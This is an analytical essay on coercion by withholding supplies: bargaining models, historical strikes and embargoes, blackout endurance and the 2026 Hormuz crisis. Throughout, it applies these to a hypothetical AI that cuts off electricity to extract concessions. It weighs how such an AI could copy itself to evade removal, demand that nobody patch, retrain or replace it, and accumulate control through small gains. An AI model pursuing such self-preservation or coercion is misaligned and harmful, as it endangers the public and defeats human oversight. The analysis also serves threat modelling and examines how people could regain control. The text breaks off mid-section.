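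We can't predict who will give in from endurance time alone, because the side that withholds a supply usually loses something each day too. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers on how to divide a sum. Each refusal uses up a round, and each side has a patience score, *d*, which is what a dollar in the next round is worth to it now. A side with a score of 0.99 loses 1% of the value with every round, while a side with 0.90 loses 10%.

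Let *d1* be the patience of the side making the first offer and *d2* the patience of the other.

1. Let *x* be the share that the first side keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share that the second side keeps when it does.
2. The second side will refuse anything worth less than waiting a round and making its own offer. The first side therefore has to give it *d2·y*, which leaves x = 1 − d2·y.
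3. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x.
4. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

If the proposer scores 0.99 for patience and the responder 0.90, the proposer gets about 92%. If the scores are reversed, the proposer gets about 9%. When both score 0.90, the proposer gets 53%, so moving first matters much less than being patient.

In the model, the responder accepts the first offer because both sides can work out what they would get by waiting. Real strikes last for weeks or months partly because neither side knows how patient the other is, and both have reasons to exaggerate their patience.

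### Seven contests

The cases below are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often strikes and embargoes succeed. They are more useful for comparing what each side demanded with what it got.

| Who withheld | Demand | Supply | Duration | Result | Who governed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster Workers' Council, 1974 | New elections and an end to the Sunningdale deal | Electricity, then fuel | Two weeks | The power-sharing executive fell | Ministers from London |
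| British miners, 1972 | Higher pay | Coal | Seven weeks | A large pay rise | The same Conservative government |
| British miners, 1974 | Higher pay | Coal | Four weeks, after a three-month overtime ban | An early election, then a large pay rise | A Labour government |
| British miners, 1984–85 | No pit closures | Coal | Almost a year | No deal, and pits closed | The same Conservative government |
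| Arab oil producers, 1973–74 | Israeli withdrawal from land taken in 1967 | Oil | Five months | Limited Israeli pullbacks and a much higher oil price | The target countries' own governments |
| China, 2025 | Lower American tariffs and looser export controls | Rare earths and magnets | April to October, then partly suspended | Tariff cuts and a one-year truce | Each country's own government |
| Iran, 2026 | An end to the war, sanctions and the American blockade | Oil and gas from the Gulf | Nine months by December, with pauses | An interim deal that collapsed | Each country's own government |

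#### Northern Ireland, 1974

In January 1974, unionists and nationalists began governing Northern Ireland together in an executive led by the unionist Brian Faulkner. The Sunningdale Agreement behind it also planned a Council of Ireland linking north and south, which many unionists saw as a step towards a united Ireland. In May the Ulster Workers' Council, a group of loyalist trade unionists, called a general strike and cut power station output.

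Nobody could store enough electricity to matter, so Northern Ireland's endurance time was close to zero. Factories closed and homes went dark for much of the day. British ministers didn't believe soldiers could run the stations without the regular engineers, and refused to negotiate with the strikers. Faulkner resigned after two weeks, which ended the executive.

Besides cutting the electricity supply, the strikers had the help of paramilitaries, who blocked roads and frightened people out of going to work. The strike was also popular among unionists, as the general election that February had suggested, when candidates opposed to Sunningdale won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats. An AI that caused a blackout would probably have no such following.

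The strike stopped power-sharing, but it didn't give unionists the majority rule many of them wanted. The British government took over instead. In 1975 voters elected a convention to propose a new constitution, and its unionist majority asked for majority rule, which Britain rejected. Some of the same politicians called another strike in 1977 to demand majority rule and tougher action against the Irish Republican Army. This time workers at Ballylumford, the main power station, refused to join, and the strike failed. Britain governed directly until 1999, when a new power-sharing executive took office under an agreement that also created a council of ministers from Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland.

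#### British miners, 1972 to 1985

In 1972 most of Britain's electricity came from coal. The power stations had stocks when the miners struck that January, but pickets stopped lorries and trains from delivering coal and other supplies. In February thousands of workers from nearby factories joined the pickets at a coke depot at Saltley in Birmingham, and the police closed its gates. The government set up an inquiry, which recommended a pay rise far above the employer's offer. The endurance formula assumes that people can move their stock to where they need it, but the pickets prevented this.

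Britain's coal miners began an overtime ban in November 1973, when oil was also scarce. To save coal, Edward Heath's Conservative government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The miners then voted for a full strike, and Heath called an election on the question of who governed Britain. Labour won fewer votes than the Conservatives but more seats, formed a government and settled the strike. The miners had helped to bring down a government, but voters chose the next one, and in 1979 they returned the Conservatives to power.

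By then a group of Conservatives under the MP Nicholas Ridley had planned for another strike. Their report recommended building up coal stocks at the power stations, arranging imports, hiring non-union lorry drivers and fitting stations to burn oil as well as coal. But in 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government dropped a plan to close pits when the miners threatened to strike, partly because much of the coal was still at the mines, where pickets could have trapped it.

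Three years later the power stations had coal stockpiled. The miners struck in March 1984, just as demand for heating was falling, and most miners in Nottinghamshire carried on working. The stations also burned far more oil, at great expense, and there were no power cuts. The strikers' families had to live on savings, food parcels and loans. In March 1985 the miners voted to go back without an agreement.

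The miners could have won. In autumn 1984 the pit deputies, who supervised safety and without whom no mine could legally operate, voted by a large majority to strike. Their strike would have shut the Nottinghamshire pits too, but they called it off after winning a change to the procedure for reviewing closures. Even with large coal stocks, the government still depended on a few thousand people it couldn't quickly replace.

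#### Oil in 1973 and rare earths in 2025

During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Arab oil producers cut output by 5% and threatened to cut a further 5% each month until Israel withdrew from the land it had occupied in 1967. They also stopped selling to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. Oil companies redirected supplies to those countries, so the embargo mattered less than the cut in production.

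The embargo did win some things. The European Community and Japan issued statements closer to the Arab position, and American diplomats worked harder for a settlement. Israeli forces pulled back a short distance in Egypt early in 1974 and in Syria that summer. But Israel still held most of the occupied land when the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March. The largest gain was the rise in the price of oil, which roughly quadrupled to almost $12 a barrel and stayed high for years. Iran, which took no part in the embargo, also gained from the higher price.

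In response to the embargo, importing countries founded the IEA in 1974 and agreed to keep emergency stocks. The United States also began its own Strategic Petroleum Reserve. In March 2026, IEA members pledged a record release from those stocks.

China had leverage in 2025 because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors. In April it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them, in response to new American tariffs that reached 145%. Some car factories stopped within weeks because they had few magnets in stock.

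The two governments cut their tariffs in May. The United States then complained that China was issuing licences too slowly, and restricted sales to China of chip-design software and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. It lifted these restrictions that summer in return for faster licensing. In October, China announced much wider controls, and President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that extended export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

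China got concessions that ordinary trade retaliation might not have won. But American tariffs stayed well above their level at the start of 2025, and each side could still withhold something the other needed. The Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If the mine and its planned magnet factory succeed, future Chinese controls will do less harm.

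### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran's closure of the strait cut supply much more. Traffic fell from about 135 ships a day to fewer than 10, according to The Straits Times' *What the US-Iran peace deal means for the Strait of Hormuz*. After Iran attacked a few ships, most owners stopped sending theirs, so it didn't have to stop each one. Gulf producers ran out of storage and halted most of their output. By April, world supply was 12.8 million barrels a day below its February level, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for May.

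Iran could close the strait but couldn't make the United States accept its terms. In mid-April the Americans began their own blockade of Iranian ports, and each side kept blocking shipping for two months. In June the two governments signed an interim deal to stop fighting, reopen the strait and negotiate for 60 days about Iran's nuclear programme. Rigzone's *Hormuz to Reopen as Iran, US Agree to Pause War* reports that Iranian state television said Iran had "officially forced" its enemies to end the war. Trump had reasons to hurry, because the war was unpopular and congressional elections were due in November. But Iran won only talks about its largest demand, the removal of sanctions.

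Iran also tried to turn the closure into lasting authority. The Persian Gulf Strait Authority, which Iran had set up in May, told shipping companies after the deal that no vessel could pass without its permit. It also claimed a right to charge insurance fees, according to Reuters' *Oil shipments rise in Hormuz while questions grow over Iran's terms*. Some ships had already paid as much as $2 million for safe passage. The shipping industry rejected any toll, and ships began using a route near the coast of Oman. The deal collapsed in July after Iranian attacks on ships, and the Americans restored their blockade.

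#### Getting around the closure

By November, crude exports from the Gulf were back to about 13 million barrels a day, 80% of their prewar level, according to Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount*. About a third went by pipeline to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. The rest went through the strait on tankers that crossed at night under American protection, with their tracking signals off, and transferred their oil to other ships on the far side.

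Counts of visible ships miss these crossings. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* cites a count of three transits on 8 November, about 4% of normal, which would suggest the strait was still almost shut. Yet in the same month the IEA forecast that world supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of the year. Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* adds that the agency's members still had 71 million barrels of their pledged emergency stocks to release.

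These workarounds are expensive and dangerous. Shipping oil to Asia has cost as much as $37 a barrel, more than five times the earlier rate, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began. Gulf countries expect to spend $20–30 billion on new pipelines over four or five years. Once the pipelines open, closing the strait will take less oil off the market.

#### Iran's own endurance

Iran had its own stock of 136 million barrels of oil outside the region, mostly on tankers off Malaysia and Singapore. It could keep selling this oil to China while the blockade held new cargoes in port. The blockade has cut Iranian exports by about 2 million barrels a day, according to The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes*. At that rate, the stock would have lasted 68 days. It seems to have lasted longer, probably in part because the Americans lifted the blockade for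 almost a month, but it was gone by the start of December. Payments from China arrive late, so Daily Sabah expected Iran's oil revenue to reach zero in mid-December.

Smuggling replaced little of Iran's lost revenue. Hindustan Times' *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz* estimates that cargoes of cooking gas, fuel and other products worth about $1 billion got past the blockade. Iran's crude sales brought in $48 billion in 2025.

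Hamidreza Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Daily Sabah that continuing oil flows had weakened Iran's leverage. He also warned that Iran might prefer to risk escalation rather than wait until it was weaker still. Attacks on ships had already increased, and the 37 confirmed in October were the most in any month of the war up to then. Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) reports that Iran's armed forces chief threatened to hit oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked Iran's energy facilities.

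The United States can't hold out indefinitely either. Its Strategic Petroleum Reserve fell to its lowest level since records began in 1982. The blockade also hasn't won the Americans what they want. In late November, Iran's foreign minister said there was no point in discussing the strait until the other side met Iran's demands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tankers struck in Hormuz as Iran hold talks with Qatar*. By early December, each side was still cutting off the other's oil and they had not reached a deal.

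### Stopping a policy, raising a price, directing a government

Strikes and embargoes succeeded most clearly when the other side could meet the demand with a single decision. Faulkner could resign, the coal board could raise wages, and the United States could cut a tariff. After the decision, supplies resumed and the two sides went on with their separate affairs.

None of these groups could keep directing the people they had coerced. The Ulster strikers vetoed one form of government, but London chose the replacement. The miners won a pay rise in 1974 but had no control over most of what the new government did. Arab producers changed what some European governments said about Israel, but gained no say over those governments' taxes or armies. This is partly because of what the groups asked for. A union that wants higher wages doesn't need to run the country, so the fact that it didn't is weak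 evidence that it couldn't have. The failure of larger demands is better evidence. Unionists asked for majority rule and didn't get it, and Israel kept most of the land the embargo was supposed to free.

Using the same threat repeatedly can look more like directing policy. Between 1972 and 1981 Britain's miners won two strikes and forced the government to retreat over pit closures without a national strike, so ministers had to consider how the miners would react before making energy policy. For about a decade the miners could veto part of what the government did. But each victory also gave the government a reason to prepare, and the veto lasted only until coal had been stockpiled at the power stations.

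The oil producers kept their gains for longer because those gains came from selling oil at a higher price. Customers complied whenever they bought a barrel, so nobody had to check whether they were following orders. But high prices also encouraged drilling elsewhere and more efficient cars, and in 1986 the price collapsed.

An AI that cut off electricity might likewise stop a law or extract a payment. To gain durable control, it would have to win new concessions faster than people reduced their dependence on it. It would also need a better tool than blackouts for enforcing orders that take more than a signature to carry out, such as changing what schools teach.

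### Would the AI or the people be in more of a hurry?

Waiting seems to favour an AI, because it doesn't get cold or hungry, faces no elections, and has chips that can run for years. People in a city without power would suffer within hours or days. If the AI's patience were 0.99 and the people's 0.90, Rubinstein's bargaining formula would give the AI 92% of whatever they were dividing.

The AI might lose its hold during the negotiations. Engineers could find and close the access it was using, the developer could retrain it, or a newer AI could replace it, perhaps one built partly to find it. Rubinstein's basic model leaves out this danger. To include it, suppose that after each refused offer there is a chance *p* that people regain control of the supply, in which case they keep everything and the AI gets nothing. With *a* for the AI's patience and *b* for the people's, the AI's share when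 it makes the first offer becomes (1 − b) / (1 − a·b·(1 − p)²). The chance of keeping its hold, 1 − p, is squared because two rounds pass between one of its offers and the next.

| Chance per round that people regain control | AI's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% |

These patience scores are invented, and people facing a blackout wouldn't know the true risk of discovery. But a modest risk clearly hurts even a very patient AI a lot. Unlike the miners, who could go back to work after losing, an AI that lost might not get another chance.

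Stockpiles would give people more time to find the AI. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance each day of losing control of the supply. The chance that it still has control when the stockpile runs out is 90% if the stockpile lasts 10 days, 55% if it lasts 60 and 16% if it lasts 180. In this example, using substitutes and rationing to stretch 60 days of fuel to 180 would cut the AI's chance of outlasting the city by more than two-thirds.

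The answer therefore depends on how long people can manage without the supplies and how long they need to remove or replace the AI. Finding and removing an AI from a damaged grid could take weeks, and training a replacement could take months. A city without pumped water has much less time. An AI would be strongest in the first few days of a cut-off, when it could plausibly demand something quick, such as a payment or the release of a file. It would be in a weaker position to demand a new data centre, which takes a year or more to build, because people would have most of that time to look for a way to remove or replace it.

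Before threatening anyone, an AI could also try to make itself harder to remove by copying itself to many networks or controlling several supplies at once. That would lower *p* and let it hold out longer, but it would also give people more places to discover it.

An impatient AI wouldn't necessarily settle for less. Like Iran in Azizi's account, it might cause more harm while it still could. Or it might use its first few days to demand terms that gave it more time, such as a promise that nobody would search for it, patch it or train a successor. People could quickly agree to this to get the power back on, but they would have to keep the promise for years.

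## How long people can live without power, networks and supplies

In a widespread power cut, services fail at different speeds because some have larger reserves than others. Electric trains stop at once, taps run until the water tanks drain, and a shortage of fertiliser hardly matters until the next harvest. An AI that controlled the electricity supply would have the most leverage through the services that fail within days.

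### What fails, and when

*Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), a study for the German parliament, describes what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. Most of the times in this table come from that scenario.

| Service | When it fails | What extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Landlines and electric trains | At once | Battery radios for public news, some diesel transport |
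| Mobile networks | Within minutes or hours | Reserving what still works for emergency crews |
| Card payments and cash machines | Within hours; many banks close within days | Guarded deliveries of cash |
| Tap water | Within hours in many places | 5,200 emergency wells, tankers, sterilising tablets |
| Petrol | Most filling stations close at once; traffic drops after 24 hours | Reserving fuel for essential users |
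| Hospitals | Impaired after 24 hours; care breaks down within a week | Fuel deliveries, moving patients out |
| Food shops | Shelves empty within a few days | State grain reserves, communal kitchens |
| Medicines | Shortages in the first week | Larger stocks, deliveries from outside |

A lack of fuel contributes to most of these failures. Hospitals, waterworks and food warehouses have generators, but most filling stations can't pump diesel without electricity. Very few large food warehouses could power themselves for more than two days, and most of their stock is frozen. Officials can therefore lengthen several of these times at once by deciding early who gets the remaining fuel.

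Hospitals would stay open longer than most pharmacies and doctors' surgeries, but they would have to take in patients from closed nursing homes and dialysis centres. Insulin, blood and dialysis fluid would run short. People whose kidneys have failed usually live only a week or two without dialysis. Petermann and colleagues expected many deaths by the end of the first week unless supplies and staff arrived from outside.

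Water is more urgent than food. A person without water dies within days, while the ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 lived for 46 to 73 days. Water also puts out fires and carries away sewage, so a city that trucks in enough to drink can still have epidemics.

Blackouts in rich countries have rarely lasted long enough to test the later rows of the table. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, people couldn't catch trains or pay by card (Müller 2025, *After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, is Germany prepared*), but the power returned within a day. *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*, by NIAC, a council that advises the American president, uses "catastrophic" only for outages that last weeks to months and affect tens of millions of people. It calls such an event "beyond modern experience".

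Shortages of spare parts and fertiliser take longer to cause harm. Ukraine needs new high-voltage transformers, but *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) reports tight world markets and long delivery times. Elsewhere, buyers of large transformers have often waited two years or more. Sri Lanka's government banned synthetic fertiliser in April 2021. The next main rice harvest fell by more than a third, although the government had lifted much of the ban by November.

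### Four populations that lost their supplies

| Population | Supply lost | Duration | Deaths | Did the authorities give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1941–44 | Nearly all food deliveries by land | 872 days | About 800,000 civilians, perhaps more | No |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | All grid power at first | Almost 11 months for the last customers | About 3,000 in just over five months | No, though the governor resigned in 2019 |
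| Cuba, since 2024 | All grid power in repeated collapses; in 2026, most imported oil | Two years so far | No reliable count | Not by autumn 2026 |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Over two-thirds of pre-war generating capacity by 2024 | Four winters, with a fifth beginning | No separate count for outages | No |

#### Ukraine

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. By August 2024, more than two-thirds of the country's pre-war generating capacity had been destroyed, damaged or occupied, according to the IEA's *10 key energy actions that can help safeguard Ukraine's fragile energy security* (2024). The IEA's *Ukraine's energy security* estimates that engineers restored 3 gigawatts (GW) before the next winter, after capacity had fallen to 12 GW.

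The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest up to then. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that conventional power stations could supply 10.5–12 GW of the roughly 18 GW needed at peak, a shortfall of a third to two-fifths before imports and renewables. On 8 February 2026, Ukrainian regions averaged almost 12 hours without power. *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), documents that people at times had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, and that some went weeks without heating in temperatures below −20°C.

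But the whole grid never went down that winter. Repair crews often restored transmission equipment within hours or days, though more than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. In January the government let wholesale electricity prices rise, and average imports more than doubled, from 775 megawatts (MW) to over 1,700 MW. The Mykolaiv water utility kept its pumps running through a 12-hour blackout with solar panels and batteries charged beforehand.

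Places with a single source of supply did worst. Troieshchyna, a Kyiv district of 260,000 people, depends on one large substation and one heating plant. Across the river, small boiler houses kept homes warmer after attacks on the large plants.

UN News (2026) reports that the war killed 1,272 civilians between December 2025 and May 2026. That figure includes deaths from missiles, drones and shelling, so it doesn't measure deaths from cold or interrupted medical care. Researchers can usually detect those deaths only by comparing total deaths with the number they would normally expect.

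The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026) reports that Russia launched its largest attack of the year on the power system on 3 November 2026, and that many people had started to leave Kyiv. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* reports that four days later President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was generating more power than it used but couldn't deliver enough of it to several regions. Adding generators at distant power stations doesn't restore power to a city whose substation is broken.

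#### Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017 and knocked out its entire grid. The power company didn't reconnect the last customers until August 2018.

The government of Puerto Rico first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. Researchers at George Washington University later compared deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number expected without the storm, and estimated that it had caused 2,975 deaths. Nishant Kishore and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed about 3,300 households and estimated 4,645 deaths by the end of December 2017, with a range of uncertainty from about 800 to 8,500.

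By the end of December, the average household in the survey had spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without a mobile signal. Respondents blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the deaths. Even so, over 99.8% of the population survived, partly because repair crews, food and generators came from the rest of the United States, and partly because well over 100,000 people moved away.

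Political authority survived too. Governor Ricardo Rosselló resigned in August 2019 after mass protests over corruption and leaked messages in which his circle mocked opponents and joked about the hurricane's dead. Anger about the disaster helped bring him down, but his successor took office under the same constitution.

#### Cuba

Cuba's national grid collapsed in October 2024 and several times afterward. In January 2026 the United States began blocking oil shipments to the island. Cuba needs a little over 100,000 barrels a day and produces about 40,000, according to El Diario NY's *Cuba sufre su octavo apagón nacional en el año* (2026). Without imports, it would lose about 60% of its normal supply.

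Cuba had eight national blackouts in 2026 by 18 September, according to El Diario NY, while CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again* (2026) counts at least six. Between collapses, daily cuts in some areas have lasted more than 20 hours. In late October the grid was already more than 1,700 MW short, roughly half of normal peak demand, when a line failure described in The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026) cut off two eastern provinces.

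People have protested, and more than a million have emigrated since 2021, but the same government was still in office during the eighth blackout. Emigration eases the pressure on the government because many of those who might have led protests leave, but the country also loses doctors and engineers.

#### Leningrad

German and Finnish forces cut Leningrad's last land route in September 1941, when about 2.5 million people were in the city. From 20 November, office workers, children and other dependants received 125 grams of bread a day, partly made from cellulose and other fillers. Trams stopped, water pipes froze and people fetched water from the river Neva. In January and February 1942, roughly 100,000 people died each month.

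Trucks crossing the ice of Lake Ladoga brought in food and took out more than 500,000 people that winter. The deliveries, evacuations and deaths left more food for each survivor. The city's communist leaders kept control of ration cards, the police and the arms factories, and Soviet troops ended the siege in January 1944.

The siege of Leningrad is strong evidence of how much suffering an organised city can absorb, but poor evidence of how people respond to demands. Hitler had decided that his army should refuse a surrender, and the city's leaders faced execution if they lost, so residents who expected to die either way had no reason to give in.

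### A year without industry

No large modern country has gone a year without electricity, so forecasts of what would happen depend on assumptions. The well-known claim that about 90% of Americans would die goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008 about electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a forthcoming novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which such a pulse leaves only about a tenth of Americans alive after a year. He asked William Graham, who chaired the government's commission on the subject, whether this was realistic.

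Graham thought it was in the right range. He admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss, but reasoned that a basically rural economy might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. Campaigners for a better-protected grid have repeated the figure ever since, sometimes as a finding of the commission, though the commission's 2008 report on infrastructure doesn't contain it.

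Graham's reasoning is weak. The United States had about 30 million people around 1860, but its population was growing quickly and it exported grain, so it could have fed more. India had well over 200 million people in 1900 with hardly any farm machinery, though it also suffered terrible famines. The United States also grows more food than it needs, including more than 350 million tonnes of maize a year. About 210 kilograms of maize would give one person 2,100 calories a day for a year, so 340 million people would need about 70 million tonnes, or a fifth of one harvest.

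Getting the maize to people would be much harder, since most of it is in the Midwest and tens of millions of people live on the coasts. They would also need clean water long before they needed the next harvest. If the railways, trucks and waterworks all stayed down, deaths could run into the tens of millions. The 90% figure might then be close, but nobody has derived it from a model of how food and water would move.

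The most detailed work on food after a loss of industry comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. They fitted a statistical model of how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation, then reduced those inputs in the model in two phases.

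| Phase | Assumption | Fall in world yields |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Farmers ration existing stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide | Roughly 15–40%, depending on the crop |
| Later years | The stocks are gone | Roughly 35–50%, and up to 75% in the worst-hit regions |

Heavily industrialised farming regions lose most. Much of Africa would lose less, because its farmers use few of these inputs today.

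Losing nearly half the world's harvest would not necessarily starve half the population, because only about 55% of crop calories feed people directly. Animals eat about 36%, and biofuels and industry use the other 9%. If harvests fell by 45% and no crops went to animals, biofuels or industry, the remaining crops would roughly match what people eat directly now, though people would lose most of their meat, milk and eggs.

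Denkenberger and his colleagues have also studied planting more land, using wood ash as fertiliser, wasting less food and returning to animals for ploughing and transport. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled*, a 2016 conference paper, they concluded that such measures together could feed everyone.

That conclusion is about what is physically possible. It assumes that people cooperate, learn the new methods in time and can move food across borders without most of today's ships and lorries. People would also have to survive on existing stores until the next harvest. Denkenberger has therefore argued for preparing radio networks that work without the grid, so that governments could tell people what to do. Unlike the loss in these models, a cut-off by an AI might leave the equipment intact. People could then restart it as soon as they regained control, but until then the AI might keep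 interfering with their substitutes.

### Surviving and continuing to resist

Survival alone does not determine whether a population gives in to a cut-off. A population can lose hundreds of thousands of people and still hold out. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a large team of American civilians and officers, tried to measure both deaths and willingness to resist in Germany. It estimated that Allied bombing had killed at least 305,000 German civilians, and it interviewed more than 3,000 Germans about how the raids had affected them.

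Bombing lowered morale. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, but they mostly kept going to work while they had a workplace to go to. They needed wages and rations, and the police punished dissent. Morale was little worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in moderately damaged ones. Tired and frightened people often became apathetic, which made them unlikely to start a revolt.

The survey's interviews in Japan found more despair. About 64% of people said that before the surrender they had felt personally unable to go on with the war. A quarter of them blamed shortages of food and other supplies, and a larger share blamed air attack. But the emperor and a handful of ministers and generals, not the public, decided to end the war.

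Hurting civilians can also push them towards the other side. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011) that American and South Vietnamese bombing tended to shift control of villages to the communist Viet Cong.

Pollsters in Ukraine question people repeatedly while the cuts are going on, which the wartime surveys couldn't do. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks people how long they are prepared to endure the war.

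| Date of poll | Prepared to endure "as long as necessary" |
|---|---|
| September and December 2025 | 62% |
| Late January 2026 | 65% |
| April 2026 | 48% |
| July–August 2026 | 61% |
| October 2026 | 62% |

The January poll took place during some of the worst outages. In it, 88% of respondents thought the attacks on the energy system were meant to force Ukraine to surrender (DW, 2026). About 40% were willing to give up the whole Donbas in return for security guarantees, a share that hardly changed that month, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainians grow skeptical about swift end to war*.

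Willingness to endure the war then dropped after the coldest weeks. In March, KIIS director Anton Hrushetskyi suggested the fall might be temporary, like one in early 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war*, 2026). By summer most of the lost support had returned, according to Censor.NET's *45% of Ukrainians believe war will continue in 2027* (2026). The October figure comes from the same outlet's *56% of Ukrainians do not expect war to end before second half* (2026). In another KIIS poll, taken as a heating season approached, 76% said Ukraine should keep fighting without concessions even if they lost power and heating (Censor.NET, *63 per cent of Ukrainians are prepared to resist and endure war*).

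These polls probably overstate the resolve of the pre-war population, because KIIS leaves out people in occupied areas and those who have moved abroad since the invasion. Respondents may also be reluctant to tell a phone interviewer that they want to give up. But the same method recorded the April fall, so it can detect a loss of resolve.

Many Ukrainians would move rather than surrender. Gradus' *Majority of Ukrainians stay home despite blackouts* reports that 43% of respondents were ready to leave home if conditions got worse, for example if the indoor temperature fell below 10°C or they went more than 48 hours without power, water or sewerage. In a December 2025 KIIS poll, 54% of respondents blamed the outages mainly on Russian shelling and 31% mainly on the Ukrainian authorities, according to RazomUA's *One in three Ukrainians blame the government for the blackouts*.

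Anger over shortages can remove a government. Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022 and couldn't buy enough fuel, medicine or cooking gas. Protesters stormed the president's residence in July, and he fled and resigned. But parliament chose his successor, and no outsider gained authority over the country. If an AI provoked a revolt by causing shortages, the next government might be more hostile to it than the last.

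People facing an AI might also care less about holding out than Ukrainians do. Ukrainians expect to lose their country if Russia wins. An AI that asked for a small payment, or for permission to keep running, would give people less reason to endure a winter without heating.

### How deep a cut would have to be

Some cut-offs have ended resistance. German armies surrounded Paris in September 1870, and its two million people ate their horses and then some of the animals in the zoo. In late January 1871, with bread almost gone, the French government agreed to an armistice. The Germans had also beaten the armies that tried to relieve the city, so hunger wasn't the only reason. Germany gained Alsace, much of Lorraine and 5 billion francs. It kept troops in France until the French finished paying in 1873, but left them to govern themselves.

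Allied navies later blockaded Germany, restricting its food imports from 1914. Estimates of the resulting civilian deaths range from about 400,000 to more than 700,000. Hungry workers went on strike in January 1918, but the government survived until the autumn, when its generals admitted that they were losing the war. Shortages weakened both France and Germany before enemy armies defeated them, whereas an AI without an army would have to rely on the shortages alone.

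But this evidence of endurance may not apply to the worst case, in which every country loses power at once and nobody can send grain or generators. Leningrad received supplies across Lake Ladoga, Ukraine imported electricity from its neighbours, and American crews helped repair Puerto Rico's grid. The populations that held out also usually kept some supply, but Petermann and colleagues thought that a blackout of several weeks would make the collapse of society almost impossible to prevent.

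A collapse could defeat people who still want to resist. To regain control of a grid, engineers have to talk to each other, travel to substations and get paid and fed. The German federal government's own networks would generally run for two to three days on emergency power. Once they failed, even people as determined as Leningrad's might be unable to organise a response. This comes close to what Pape calls military denial, since it would make every plan for regaining control fail. Small groups could still act on their own, though, because a crew that knows where the AI's servers are doesn't need a national network to cut off their power.

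However, each step towards collapse also leaves less for a coercer to control. As an invented example, suppose that a mild cut has a 20% chance of making people obey and leaves 90% of the economy working, while a severe one has a 90% chance and leaves 10%. On average, the coercer would control 18% of the economy after the mild cut and 9% after the severe one. An AI that wanted only to survive might not care about the economy at all, but one that still needed human workers and industry would lose its own supplies as well.

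A severe power cut also makes it harder for an AI to keep a promise to end it. According to El Diario NY, when Cuba's grid collapses completely, engineers first power small areas from sources that start easily, such as solar panels, hydroelectric plants and small engines. They then connect these areas and send power to the large thermal plants that provide most of the supply. This can be slow even without interference, so a city that obeyed an AI might wait days for relief without knowing whether the AI had kept its word.

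If phones and the internet stay down, the AI also can't tell a school what to teach or find out whether the school complied, and the council can't pass the instruction on. An AI that wanted people to carry out its orders would therefore have to leave some networks working, and people could use those networks to organise against it.

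## How small concessions can add up to control

An AI that controlled a city's electricity could use a blackout to demand something small, such as a promise that nobody would switch it off this year, and come back later for more. This approach, known as salami tactics, seeks a series of gains, each too small to be worth fighting over. It leads to control only if each gain makes the next one easier to get.

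### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some division of the prize should normally suit each of them better than a war. The American political scientist James Fearon started from this point in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He examined five common explanations of war and argued that three of them don't identify what stops the two sides from finding such a deal.

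In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this bargaining model to AIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can plan strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. Suppose such an AI and people want the same resources, and the winner of a conflict would take whatever was left of them. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the resources that fighting would destroy, the AI can expect p(1 − d) from a conflict and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides would prefer a deal over fighting if the deal gave the AI more than p(1 − d) but less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

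The table assumes that a conflict would destroy a fifth of the pot.

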